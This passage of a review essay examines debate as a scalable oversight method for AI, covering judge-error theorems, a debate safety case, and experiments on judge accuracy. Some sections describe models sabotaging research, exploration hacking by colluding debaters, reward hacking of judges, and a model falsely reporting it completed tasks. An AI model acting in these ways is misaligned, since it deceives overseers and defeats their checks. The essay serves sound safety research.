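The theorem again takes the payoffs as given, and it requires them to favor the good statements without exception. Buzaglo and colleagues acknowledge that this requirement may be too restrictive in some settings. Even where it holds, "good" means only that a statement earns more. One of their examples of a good set is all grammatically correct sentences, which includes false ones.

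## Debate when the judge can be wrong

The theorems in the previous section define the truth by the judge's answers, so the judge cannot be wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues ended their 2023 paper by asking whether debate could still work if the oracle were wrong on a limited set of questions, either arbitrary or random. Later work shows that a modified debate can tolerate a small share of misjudged questions, but an honest debater then loses whenever a few more errors could overturn her conclusion. And if the debaters have to learn what convinces the judge, a few wrong verdicts can lead to many times as many wrong answers.

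### Errors in unknown places

In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) considers human judges who are usually right but make some systematic errors. Irving assumes that people are wrong on at most a share ε of questions drawn from a distribution μ, and that nobody knows which questions those are. Confirmation bias is one possible source of these errors, as Recchia, Mangat and colleagues point out in *Confirmation Bias*.

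Suppose μ consists of 10,000 equally likely questions and ε is 1%, so people misjudge up to 100 of them. In an ordinary debate, a dishonest Alice can try to break up a false claim so that the dispute always ends at one of those 100. If she succeeds, a judge who is right about 99% of ordinary questions would be wrong in all her debates. Irving distinguishes the natural distribution, the questions people normally receive, from the induced distribution, the questions trained debaters put to them, because a low error rate on the first does not guarantee a low error rate on the second.

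To counter this, Irving gives Bob, who argues against Alice, a limited right to overrule the judge:

1. Bob chooses a set of questions that makes up at most a share ε of μ.
2. Whenever the debate reaches a question in that set, Bob can replace the judge's answer with any answer he likes.

If Alice's false claim depends on the 100 misjudged questions, Bob can choose exactly those and supply the right answers. But he can also overrule correct answers, so an honest Alice needs some redundancy in her argument. Irving concludes that if both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win if and only if she has an argument robust to a share ε of errors.

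If a debater's conclusion needs 50 separate yes answers, her opponent, Bob, can win by overruling one of them. Suppose instead that the conclusion depends on the majority answer to 501 questions, and that the correct answer to each is yes. Overturning it would take 251 changed answers, so it would survive even if people's own mistakes changed 100 and Bob changed another 100.

Bob can't write out his set because there are too many possible questions. Irving instead saves a copy of Bob, called Cliff, once the debaters have seen the main question. Whenever the judge answers a question, Cliff decides whether Bob may overrule the answer. Cliff returns to the saved state each time, which keeps his decisions consistent. Before the debate, the organizers show Cliff a sample of questions from μ to check that he doesn't let Bob overrule too many answers. With ε at 1%, he should allow at most about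 10 in 1,000 to be overruled, and 20 would suggest that he is exceeding the limit.

Cliff would have to work out a great deal in advance, which could be very hard. Irving is also unsure how much of the result would still hold if the debaters had realistic limits on their computing power.

### Choosing the error limit

The protocol needs a value for ε, the limit on the judge's error rate, and a choice of μ, the distribution of questions over which that rate is measured. If μ is the distribution induced by the debaters, developers can observe it by watching trained debaters, but a low error rate is hard to assume when one debater may be looking for the judge's mistakes. A low error rate is more plausible on natural questions, but developers may not know their distribution. Irving acknowledges that the limit on errors is an assumption in either case.

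In a comment on the post, Wei Dai asked how anyone could choose ε when many important questions have no known answers to check people's answers against. Irving replied that on some questions, a larger team with more expertise and time gives more accurate answers, and developers could estimate ε by comparing those with ordinary answers if μ were known. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until the protocol stopped making progress on useful tasks and then lower it slightly, though Irving conceded that this option "isn't amazing".

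Setting ε by what the task can tolerate, rather than by how often people are wrong, seems weak. If people misjudge 3% of questions and progress stops when ε reaches 1%, developers would set ε just below 1%, and the protocol's guarantee would not apply.

Wei Dai also worried about narrow topics, using the analogy of an oracle that knows whether any given computer program eventually stops. Only a tiny fraction of the oracle's answers are relevant to any one program, so Bob could overrule every relevant one. Similarly, with human judges, if only 80 of the 10,000 questions concern a certain branch of chemistry, Bob can overrule every answer about it, so Alice can't establish anything on that topic. Irving's reply didn't address this point, and in the version with Cliff, Bob does see the main question before choosing what to reject. Measuring ε on chemistry questions alone would limit Bob to a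 small share of them, but people's error rate on that topic might be well above 1%.

Another commenter, RogerDearnaley, argued that human error needs a much richer model, because people make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or manipulated. In Irving's model, a person's answer depends only on the question, so the model doesn't cover a debater who flatters or confuses the judge.

### Learning from a judge who sometimes errs

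Irving asks which arguments would win between ideal debaters. In training, debaters must also discover what convinces the judge. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, model this as a sequence of rounds:

1. A yes-or-no question arrives, and Alice proposes an answer.
2. Alice and Bob exchange a fixed number of arguments.
3. The judge gives a verdict, which both debaters see. They never learn the true answer.

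The true answer is the one Alice could defend against every possible reply, so even an accurate judge can give a wrong verdict if the debaters argue badly. A round counts as a mistake if Alice's proposed answer is untrue, whatever the verdict.

The debaters start with a list of possible judges that includes the real one. Lechner and colleagues define the debate learning dimension, d, as the smallest limit on mistakes that a deterministic strategy can guarantee if the debaters cooperate and every verdict is sound. They then allow up to k corrupted rounds, in which the verdict may differ from the one the real judge should have given.

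One of their examples shows how many mistakes these rounds can cause. A single question comes up repeatedly, and there are 40 possible arguments. Either the true answer is no and the judge always says no, or it is yes and the judge says yes only on hearing one particular argument. The debaters don't know which case holds or which argument would work. They can test two arguments per round, so testing all 40 takes 20 rounds. If Alice alternates between yes and no during those rounds, she makes 10 mistakes, and d is 10.

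If an adversary turns the judge's first 20 yes verdicts into no, the debaters can no longer rule out an argument after one failure and need to try each one 21 times. That takes 420 rounds, and Alice makes 210 mistakes if she keeps alternating. Other strategies do better, but Lechner and colleagues prove that every strategy makes on the order of kd mistakes in examples of this kind.

The proof gives an average of about kd mistakes, or 200 here. It doesn't account for how a long run of "no" verdicts makes "no" more likely to be the true answer. Correcting for this roughly halves the average but doesn't change its order of growth.

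In ordinary online learning, by contrast, the learner sees the correct answer after each prediction, except that up to k of these answers may be corrupted. The learner then makes at most k + O(√(kL) + L) mistakes, where L is the Littlestone dimension, the counterpart of d. The table compares the bounds for d = L = 10 and k = 20. The two dimensions apply to different problems, so setting them equal is only an illustration.

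| Setting | Bound | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, sound verdicts | d | 10 |
| Debate, corrupted verdicts, lower bound for the example | about kd/2 | about 100 |
| Debate, corrupted verdicts, general upper bound | 16kd | 3,200 |
| Ordinary online learning, corrupted answers | k + √(kL) + L, taking the constant as 1 | about 44 |

In ordinary online learning, the share of wrong predictions approaches the share of corrupted answers over time. In debate, the harm from corrupted verdicts can be proportional to d, so the error rate may stay several times higher than the corruption rate.

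The upper bound of 16kd comes from a strategy that runs 4k copies of the best learner, or 80 for k = 20. Alice proposes the answer that most copies favor, while one randomly chosen copy supplies the arguments and learns from the verdict. At most 20 copies receive a corrupted verdict, so at least 60 remain sound. When the majority is wrong, at least 40 copies are wrong, including at least 20 sound ones, so the chosen copy is both sound and wrong with a probability of at least a quarter. Each sound copy can make at most 10 such mistakes, which gives at most 800 across the 80 copies, so the majority makes at most 3,200 mistakes on average.

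This guarantee requires a very reliable judge. Random answers are wrong half the time, so a limit of 3,200 mistakes improves on guessing only after 6,400 rounds. Fewer than one verdict in 320 may therefore be corrupted. The strategy also needs a limit on k in advance, which raises the same problem as choosing ε.

The pattern of errors matters as well as their number. In another example, random arguments lead a sound judge to the true answer 75% of the time, so the debaters can find it by taking the majority of past verdicts, making fewer than nine mistakes on average. If a random third of verdicts are always wrong, the judge gives the true answer half the time and the debaters learn nothing from past verdicts. If the judge instead reversed a random third of verdicts, including wrong ones, 58% would still be right, and the debaters could eventually find the true answer by taking the majority.

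The lower bound of order kd depends on a specially constructed set of judges and on an adversary who sees the arguments before deciding which verdicts to corrupt. Human errors may be less damaging. But Lechner and colleagues give no estimate of d for human judges, so a developer can't use the theorem to determine how much error is acceptable.

### An accurate judge and a passive opponent

Lechner and colleagues also show that debate can fail even when every verdict is sound. The failure depends on what the debaters try to minimize. Earlier theory assumes that each debater tries to lose as few rounds as possible.

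In their example, Alice answers the same question repeatedly and has two possible arguments. One is decisive, so the judge gives the true answer whatever Bob says. With the other, the judge agrees with Bob. Alice knows neither the true answer nor which argument is decisive. She picks an answer and an argument at random, keeps that pair while it wins, and tries another when it loses.

In Bob's worst case, Alice has the true answer and the decisive argument from the start, and he loses every round. No strategy can improve that worst case, so judged by it alone, every strategy is equally good, including always agreeing with Alice. But a quarter of the time, she starts with the wrong answer and the weak argument. If Bob agrees with her, she wins and never changes her answer. Over 1,000 rounds, she is on average wrong at least 250 times but loses at most 1.5 rounds, so training would seem to have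 succeeded to anyone who watched only her win rate.

Lechner and colleagues propose that Bob minimize regret, which here counts only the losses he could have avoided. His optimal strategy is then to object every time, and Alice makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average. This problem may be less serious in practice, because ordinary reinforcement learning rewards Bob for each win and would probably teach him to object. The example still shows that an accurate judge isn't enough if the opponent has no reason to find flaws.

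Minimizing regret doesn't always work either. In another example, debaters who minimize their worst-case regret can be wrong half the time, while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake. Lechner and colleagues suggest that developers explore training with cooperating agents. However, their theory assumes that cooperating debaters want to find the true answer. Alignment training is supposed to produce that motive, and the original case for debate was that it might work even if the debaters lacked it.

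### From a theorem to a safety case

A safety case gives the reasons and evidence for believing that a system won't cause serious harm in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would need to show before relying on debate. The hypothetical system is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. It works in an offline data center for perhaps 12 hours and sends back something like a research paper, and then the developers reset the data center. The main danger the paper covers is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by reporting false results.

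The argument has four main claims:

1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game, in which neither debater could gain much by adopting a different policy.
2. In any such equilibrium, the agent is wrong in at most a certain share of cases.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate low while the agent is in use.
4. At that error rate, the agent can't cause unacceptable harm.

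The agent's error rate is separate from Irving's ε, which concerns the people who judge the agent. Claims 1 and 2 connect the two, because together they imply that the agent has a low error rate once training has converged. Roughly, when rewards have stopped improving, the debaters have reached a local equilibrium. This is also close to a global equilibrium, provided they haven't left a much better strategy untried. There, the agent's answers match those of an exhaustive debate, apart from small disturbances. In an exhaustive debate, a judge would rule on every possible line of argument, which would take far too much work. Buhl and colleagues hypothesize that its answers would be true, so the agent's answers should mostly be true as well.

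| What must hold | Proposed evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic training can find the equilibrium | Fast algorithms exist for much simpler games | A result for debate between neural networks |
| The debaters have left no much better strategy untried | Exploration guarantees | A reliable way to obtain them |
| Human judges have limited systematic error | Trial debates, checked against known answers where possible | A threshold for "low enough", and evidence for questions without known answers |
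| The model that imitates the judges is faithful | Tests that it lacks the ability to deceive | Assurance that such tests work for capable models |
| Small disturbances don't change the answer | None yet | Any support for the claim |

Debate theorems can help with the step from equilibrium to exhaustive debate. Buhl and colleagues expected prover–estimator debate to supply a proof that obfuscated arguments don't win, and a version of that theorem now exists. But such a theorem can't show that exhaustive debate finds the truth, because people, or a model that imitates them, judge every branch. If they share a blind spot, every branch it affects may be wrong. Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case to establish.

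Buhl and colleagues call the lack of exploration guarantees a major gap. Without them, a model might engage in exploration hacking, which means deliberately avoiding a high-reward strategy so that training doesn't reinforce it. For example, the two debaters, Alice and Bob, might both stay silent about a flaw they don't want people to notice. Rewards would level off and training would look finished. One proposed test would train Bob further while keeping Alice fixed. If Alice's reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that the debaters weren't holding back. However, they note that more exploration doesn't necessarily help if the reward itself is bad, so this gap can't be closed independently of the one about human judges.

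Claim 4 depends heavily on the error rate. Suppose the agent takes 2,000 actions per run and needs at least ten bad ones to sabotage a project. If 0.1% of its actions are bad, independently of one another, the chance of ten or more is about 1 in 20,000. If the true rate is 0.5%, the chance is 54%.

Systematic errors make the calculation worse because they cluster. Developers would also see an average rate of 0.1% if one run in 200 contained 400 bad actions and the others contained none. This could happen if the judge had a blind spot about one research topic. The chance of sabotage in a given run would then be as high as 1 in 200, even though the average was correct.

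As a further safeguard, a separately trained version of the model would debate each finished paper several times, and the company would use the paper only if it passed every time. But a false paper could still pass every debate if it relied on a mistake the judge makes consistently.

Buhl and colleagues say that their argument "is not strong with current techniques", and it covers only settings where a few errors do little damage. They wrote the sketch to identify missing research, and it seems useful for that. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) argues more broadly that alignment safety cases often justify a system after developers have built it, whereas engineers in safety-critical industries use safety cases to manage hazards throughout a system's life. The debate sketch partly avoids this problem because it covers training and continues into deployment.

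### Errors that reviewers don't notice

Three of the sketch's authors have since helped write a more pessimistic paper, *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026). Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, all from the UK AI Security Institute, consider a plan in which AI agents do a growing share of the work of showing that the next generation of agents is safe. They argue that the plan could produce convincing but badly mistaken safety assessments even if no agent tries to sabotage it.

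The argument centers on "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. An example is deciding how far the results of an experiment on a small, deliberately misaligned model apply to a much more capable one. If people train agents on their own flawed judgments of such work, the agents will make mistakes that the same people miss in review.

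Human researchers make undetected mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect that those of AI agents will be harder to find:

- Training for human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves those they miss, as in the earlier examples of self-rewarding and faulty checkers.
- Agents may make mistakes that no human would make, so reviewers don't look for them. An agent might name a file in a way that reveals to the model under test that it is taking a test for deception.
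- Agents share weights and training data, so their mistakes are more likely to coincide.
- They can produce more research than people can carefully review.
- They may eventually rely on arguments that people can't follow.

Papers that are individually sound can together lead to a false conclusion. Suppose a reviewer starts with even odds that a new agent is safe, then reads ten papers whose results are each twice as likely if the agent is safe as if it is not. If the reviewer treats the results as independent, the odds rise to 1,024 to 1, a probability of 99.9%. If all ten rest on the same doubtful assumption and provide only as much evidence as one paper, the odds should be 2 to 1, or 67%. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that existing debate protocols can solve this problem, because the protocols have no good way to combine correlated evidence.

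In other sciences, later experiments often expose such mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research can't rely on this, because an overoptimistic assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous system before anyone found the error.

As evidence that current models misreport their work, Bowkis and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-5.5 falsely said it had completed an impossible programming task in 29% of samples. This result doesn't establish the main claim, because the testers could tell that the model was lying. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch, and their argument is mostly a prediction about harder work.

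*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026) offers a more encouraging result. It reports progress by automated researchers on ten known alignment failures and includes a comparison with 28 people experienced in AI safety. Public benchmarks or automated audits could measure progress on each failure, so the work didn't depend on the kind of judgment that worries Bowkis and colleagues. The paper cites their argument and acknowledges that its results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. It is good evidence that automation can help where progress is measurable, but it doesn't test the institute's prediction. A direct test would need questions whose answers the experimenters know but the judges can't easily check.

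## How accurate debate judges have proved in experiments

Most debate experiments use questions whose answers the experimenters know but the judge can't easily work out. In experiments since 2023, debate has helped some judges and not others, and skilful presentation can still sway judges towards a wrong answer. Training models through debate has slowed their exploitation of the judge, but in the main experiment this required strict limits on what the critic could write. No study has yet measured the judge error rate that the debate theorems depend on.

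### The early record

Early experiments gave the debaters information that the judge lacked. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes a typical design, in which the debaters have read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words that the judge has not read, and can show the judge verified quotations from it. Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, and that answer is wrong half the time.

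Michael and colleagues (2023) found that debate beat consultancy in this setting when the debaters were people, and Khan and colleagues (2024) found the same for language models. But *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) points out that the advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage, so some of the benefit may come from the quotations rather than the arguments. Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested weak model judges on a wider range of tasks. When no information was hidden from the judge, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

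### When a critic helps a weaker judge

Elasky and colleagues hid no information from the judge. One model, acting as the proposer, solved a problem. The same model, acting as the critic, decided whether it agreed with the solution. Both then argued their positions, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, only the proposer argued, defending the solution it had chosen. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 logic puzzles about colored grids.

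The results are macro-F1 scores, which give equal weight to recognizing correct and wrong solutions. Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for correct solutions and one for wrong ones. Each F1 score combines the share of those solutions that the judge identifies with the share of its "correct" or "wrong" verdicts that are right. If 61% of solutions are correct, a judge that accepts every solution has an accuracy of 61% but a macro-F1 of 38%.

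The last two columns show how often the judge did its own checking when it reached a right verdict.

| Debater and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 | Checked, consultancy | Checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
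| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 points (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

With a simpler prompt, the first gain fell to 7.3 points, which Elasky and colleagues consider the safer estimate.

The paper proposes two conditions for debate to help. First, the critic must be better at telling correct solutions from wrong ones than a judge who sees only the solution. In the last two pairings, the critic had little or no advantage. Second, the judge must check the critic's points instead of just summarizing them. Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so the experiment can't separate their effects from each other or from general ability. The stronger model was better at checking solutions than at producing them in all five pairings, but debate helped in only three, so this simpler measure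 did not predict when debate would help.

In the successful pairings, the judge's macro-F1 ended up within three points of the critic's. Leaving out the later rebuttals changed at most 6% of verdicts. Debate therefore seems to have worked much like a second opinion from a better grader. The critic could agree with the proposer, whereas in the theorems Bob gains only if Alice loses, so these results provide little evidence about whether an honest debater would beat a dishonest one.

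Most of the improvement came from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions. Elasky and colleagues report that the false positive rate fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points while the false negative rate stayed about the same. They appear to have calculated these rates as shares of all verdicts, because a drop of that size among wrong solutions alone would be too small to explain the gains in F1. If a quarter of solutions are wrong, a drop of 7.3 points as a share of all verdicts equals a drop of about 29 points in the false positive rate as defined earlier.

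This matters if the verdicts serve as rewards, because training then reinforces the wrong solutions that the judge accepts, as in the experiments with faulty checkers. A correct solution that the judge rejects only goes unrewarded. Elasky and colleagues did not train a model on the verdicts, so they haven't shown that the better labels lead to a better policy.

### People who start with the wrong belief

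Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, studied whether debate can correct mistaken beliefs. They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. Someone who thinks that supersonic airliners never existed, for instance, is likely to accept a false statement about US policy towards them. About half the participants began with a mistaken belief of this kind. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated each pair, one arguing for each statement, with three short turns each.

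The study collected 507 human judgments in five experiments. In the basic debate experiment, accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it (p = 0.028). These percentages match 38 and 53 people out of 92. In the consultancy experiment, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

This result is reasonable evidence that debate can move people away from a false belief, but weak evidence that debate makes them reliable judges. With 92 people, the margin of error on the final accuracy is about ten points either way, so their accuracy may be no better than guessing. The nine-point lead over consultancy is also within the margin of error. The debate group had more room to improve because it started below 50%.

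Human judges were more often right when they were more confident. Carro and colleagues pooled the judgments that people made after debates and found that 61.3% were right overall, compared with 74% of those made with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100. A developer could use only the confident verdicts as a training signal, but would have to discard most of the data.

### Presentation and deference

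The debaters in that study were not trying to exploit weaknesses in the judge. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) deliberately gave one side a rhetorical advantage. Language models argued over who was guilty in four detective stories with known solutions, one accusing the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In 64 of the 68 debates, one side used a style meant to trigger a known bias, for example by adding unnecessary length or technical jargon, while the evidence from the story stayed essentially the same. Each of 369 participants read one debate and chose a suspect.

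The manipulations moved verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points on average, with a 95% interval from 2.9 to 14.2. None of the four styles had a significant effect on its own. The estimate covers only debates in which the style had already swayed at least one of six model judges and pushed none the other way, because Liu and colleagues dropped the rest. They also told the models which styles to use, so the study does not show that debaters would learn them in training.

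Going by the published figures, judges identified the culprit about 52% of the time, whether or not a debate contained a manipulation. Half of the manipulations favored the true side, so their effects may have canceled out. The stories were hard because the innocent suspect was the one earlier readers had most often blamed. The experiment had no comparison group without a debate, so it can't show whether debate helped.

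Accuracy was 63% when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute this difference to speaking order. However, the truthful side spoke first in every debate about two of the stories and second in every debate about the other two, so the difference could also arise because the first two stories were easier.

The paper also reports that judges who explained their choice in writing sided with the manipulated side in 121 of 196 cases (62%). Across all 297 manipulated debates, the share was about 59%. The 88 participants who correctly named the manipulated side chose it less often than others did, but identified the culprit about as accurately (52% versus 51%). Confidence didn't predict accuracy either, since the most confident judges were right less than half the time.

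Judges can also go wrong by deferring to a model. Recchia and colleagues asked 192 people four hard questions each, on law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language. Participants could question a chatbot they knew was usually right. Half first read the chatbot's arguments for both possible answers, which amounts to a debate with one turn per side.

Those who read both arguments were right 73% of the time and the others 69%, a difference that was not significant. The chatbot alone was right 75% of the time, so copying its answer would have scored higher than either group. Reading both sides improved accuracy on questions the chatbot got wrong, but it also made people less willing in general to move towards the chatbot's answer, which was usually right.

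In a second experiment, participants became more confident in a model's answers after researching them online, even when those answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues caution that these results apply only to the simple protocols they tested. They also reanalyzed an earlier, more encouraging study of people working with chatbots. Its participants may have done well by relying on their own knowledge when they had it and deferring to the chatbot otherwise. This strategy provides no oversight once the model knows everything the person knows.

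### Model judges and juries

If people cannot judge enough debates, developers may use weaker models as judges. Carro and colleagues tested eight such models. The table shows how accurate six of them were before and after reading the debates, when they were given no instruction about what to believe.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
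| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | No |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

The paper's title contrasts people with models, but the comparison is uneven. The human group began at 41% accuracy, while most of these models already knew the right answer and had little room to improve. In another test, the researchers gave half of the model judges a true belief about the topic and half a false one, so they began close to 50%. GPT-4o then gained 7 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 10, both significantly. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell slightly, and among its judges with a false belief it fell from 13% to 8%. Whether debate corrects a model seems to depend heavily on the model.

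Several judges might do better than one if their mistakes differ. Carro and colleagues tested this by combining human judgments they had already collected. The majority vote was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. When they weighted votes by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Individual judges were right 61.3% of the time after a debate, so most of the improvement came from the debate, and voting added one to four points. Group discussion did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before it and 62.2% after.

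For juries of models, the mix of judges mattered more than the number:

- Votes by three or seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 did not become significantly more accurate after a debate.
- When three copies had to reach a consensus, discussion lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%.
- In juries of seven drawn from several models, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. In juries of seven copies, it fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, though this fall was not significant.

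In juries of seven copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In mixed juries, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. This supports using different models in a jury. But the researchers had assigned false beliefs to just under or just over half of each jury, and juries with naturally occurring errors may behave differently.

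### Judges under training pressure

Debaters in training would learn from the judge's verdicts, but in the studies so far they generally have not. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), an early attempt at debate training, reported that judge accuracy rose by four percentage points on questions about passages the judge could not see. The experimenters assigned each debater a side.

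In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained a model in the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems, letting it choose its own answers. They used reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a model supplies the reward. A smaller model judged eight times whether the final answer was correct, and the reward was r, the share of favorable verdicts. In the debate version, the trained model also learned to act as a critic, for which its reward was 1 − r. The researchers used the true answers only to measure progress.

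Without a critic, the reward kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell, because the policy learned to write solutions that the judge rated highly whether or not they were correct. The researchers tracked the judge's performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the correctness of the solutions. This coefficient always has the same sign as Youden's index. It fell steadily without a critic but stayed stable for much longer with one.

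Peak accuracy was 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without, compared with 77.3% for training on the true answers. Kenton and colleagues consider debate's stability more important than its two-point gain. That seems right, since developers who lack true answers wouldn't know when to stop the version without a critic. However, the debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the model to solve problems, so slower training may explain some of the delay in exploitation.

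The result also depended on a word limit. In preliminary runs without one, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every debate, because the judge favored length. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training by default leads players to exploit the judge, unless developers restrict the players.

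In a further experiment, the researchers weakened the judge by removing its reasoning. Its verdicts deteriorated faster, but letting the policy answer the critic made up for part of the loss. In another, they trained a critic using the true answers. It learned to recognize wrong solutions, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the right verdict. A debater may know the truth and still be unable to persuade a particular judge of it. The theorems rule this out for basic claims by defining the truth as whatever the judge answers.

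Kenton and colleagues contrast their findings with those of a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026). The accuracy of solutions rose there too, but the critic learned to win with baseless objections and exploitation of the judge got worse. One difference Kenton and colleagues point out is that Wells and colleagues used easier problems, which the starting model had largely mastered. They think this led Wells and colleagues to handicap the model by limiting the length of its reasoning.

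It is also unclear whether the critic needs training. In 2026, Arcadia Alignment approximated debate training by selection. For each of 28 questions, a model wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each, and a weaker judge scored every pair. The researchers selected the solutions that did best against the critiques. On programming problems, selecting by the judge's score alone lowered accuracy, and adding a critic removed this effect. Selecting the most damaging critiques made no measurable difference.

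By contrast, Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary tests that an untrained critic was no better than no critic. One possible reason is that selecting from 50 solutions puts less pressure on the judge than a long training run does. Arcadia Alignment suggests that a trained critic may help only after the policy has learned to beat a fixed critic.

Prover–estimator debate has the best guarantees against obfuscated arguments but has had little testing. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou describe its first full implementation with trained language models. They report misaligned incentives even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions.

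### What the studies measure in the theorems' terms

| Study | What it measures | Nearest quantity in a debate theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Elasky and colleagues | Judge errors when the critic may agree | None, because the theorems assume opposed debaters |
| Carro and colleagues | Accuracy of verdicts on whole debates | Completeness and soundness, but for untrained debaters |
| Liu and colleagues | Effect of style on verdicts when the evidence is unchanged | None, because the theorems assume that the judge's answer depends only on the question |
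| Recchia and colleagues | Accuracy and confidence of people who can consult the model | None |
| Kenton and colleagues | Judge's correlation with the truth during training, and win rates between successive versions of the players | Distance from equilibrium, but only against nearby versions |
| Arcadia Alignment | Accuracy of the solutions that best survive sampled critiques | Result of optimal play, but only among the samples |

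The 57.6% accuracy in the human study is not directly comparable with the 60% completeness of doubly-efficient debate. The theorem's figure holds for an honest Alice against any opponent, and repeating the debate can raise it to 99%, whereas more debates would not necessarily help people who share a false belief.

Kenton and colleagues come closest to testing the claim that training reaches an equilibrium. They matched each player against versions of its opponent from slightly earlier and later in training, and neither player improved consistently after about 40% of the run. This suggests a local equilibrium, though not necessarily a global one.

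No study estimates ε, the share of basic questions that people misjudge, or ρ, the stability of real arguments. A wrong verdict on a whole debate could come from the judge or from a debater who missed the best reply. To estimate ε, experimenters would need to collect the small questions on which trained debaters end their disputes, and ask the judges those with known answers separately.

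## What the cases share and where they differ

Only one of the eleven results below comes from a paper that measured its judges' error rate. That paper measured an average over finished answers, but its proof requires error limits that hold at every step.

| Result | What it guarantees | Assumption about the judge | How the assumption enters the proof | Measured in the same paper? | Known failure |
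|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust-region bound (Schulman and colleagues) | Average reward never falls | The reward is the goal | Every term comes from the reward | No | Reward rises while quality falls |
| DPO (Rafailov and colleagues) | The same best policy as RLHF | Choices follow Bradley–Terry scores | The formula links choices to the policy | No | A small shared bias becomes a large one |
| SPPO (Wu and colleagues) | The average policy approaches a Nash equilibrium | Its preferences are correct | They are the payoffs of the game | No | A rare answer that the judge wrongly prefers takes over |
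| Self-rewarding (Fu and colleagues) | The model becomes confident in its top answers | None about correctness | The reward is the model's own log-probability | No | A wrong answer that starts ahead takes over |
| GRPO with a faulty checker (Rad and colleagues) | Wrong answers die out | Youden's index is positive, and all wrong answers fare alike | The sign of the index sets the direction of learning | No, the researchers chose the error rates | A rare, favored error reverses the gains |
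| Iterated amplification (Christiano and colleagues) | Informally, each round adds ability and keeps alignment | A person splits and combines questions well | It is the inductive step | No, a program played the person | Small errors compound |
| Step-by-step selection (Sunkaraneni and colleagues) | A limit on how often a long chain fails | The critic never rejects a good step, and the comparator always beats chance | It limits failure at each step | Yes, as averages over finished answers | Persistent errors survive repeated votes |
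| Doubly-efficient debate (Brown-Cohen and colleagues) | The right verdict at least 60% of the time | The raters' balance of opinion is correct | It defines the right answer | No | A shared misjudgment counts as the truth |
| Prover–estimator debate (Brown-Cohen and colleagues) | An honest prover with a stable argument earns a minimum payoff | Human answers to basic questions are correct | They settle the last round | No | Sound but fragile arguments lose |
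| Debate with an error allowance (Irving) | The honest side wins if its argument is robust | People misjudge at most a share ε of questions | The opponent may overrule that share | No | Sound arguments on narrow topics lose |
| Learning through debate (Lechner and colleagues) | A limit on the average number of mistakes | At most k verdicts are corrupted | The limit grows in proportion to k | No | A few wrong verdicts cause many wrong answers |

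In about half of these results, the judge's scores or answers define the target, so measuring the judge would not strengthen the proof. Measurement is necessary when a developer claims that the trained model is better in some further sense, such as giving more correct answers. The results for checkers, step-by-step selection and debate with errors include claims about the judge that could be false, which is an advantage because someone can test them.

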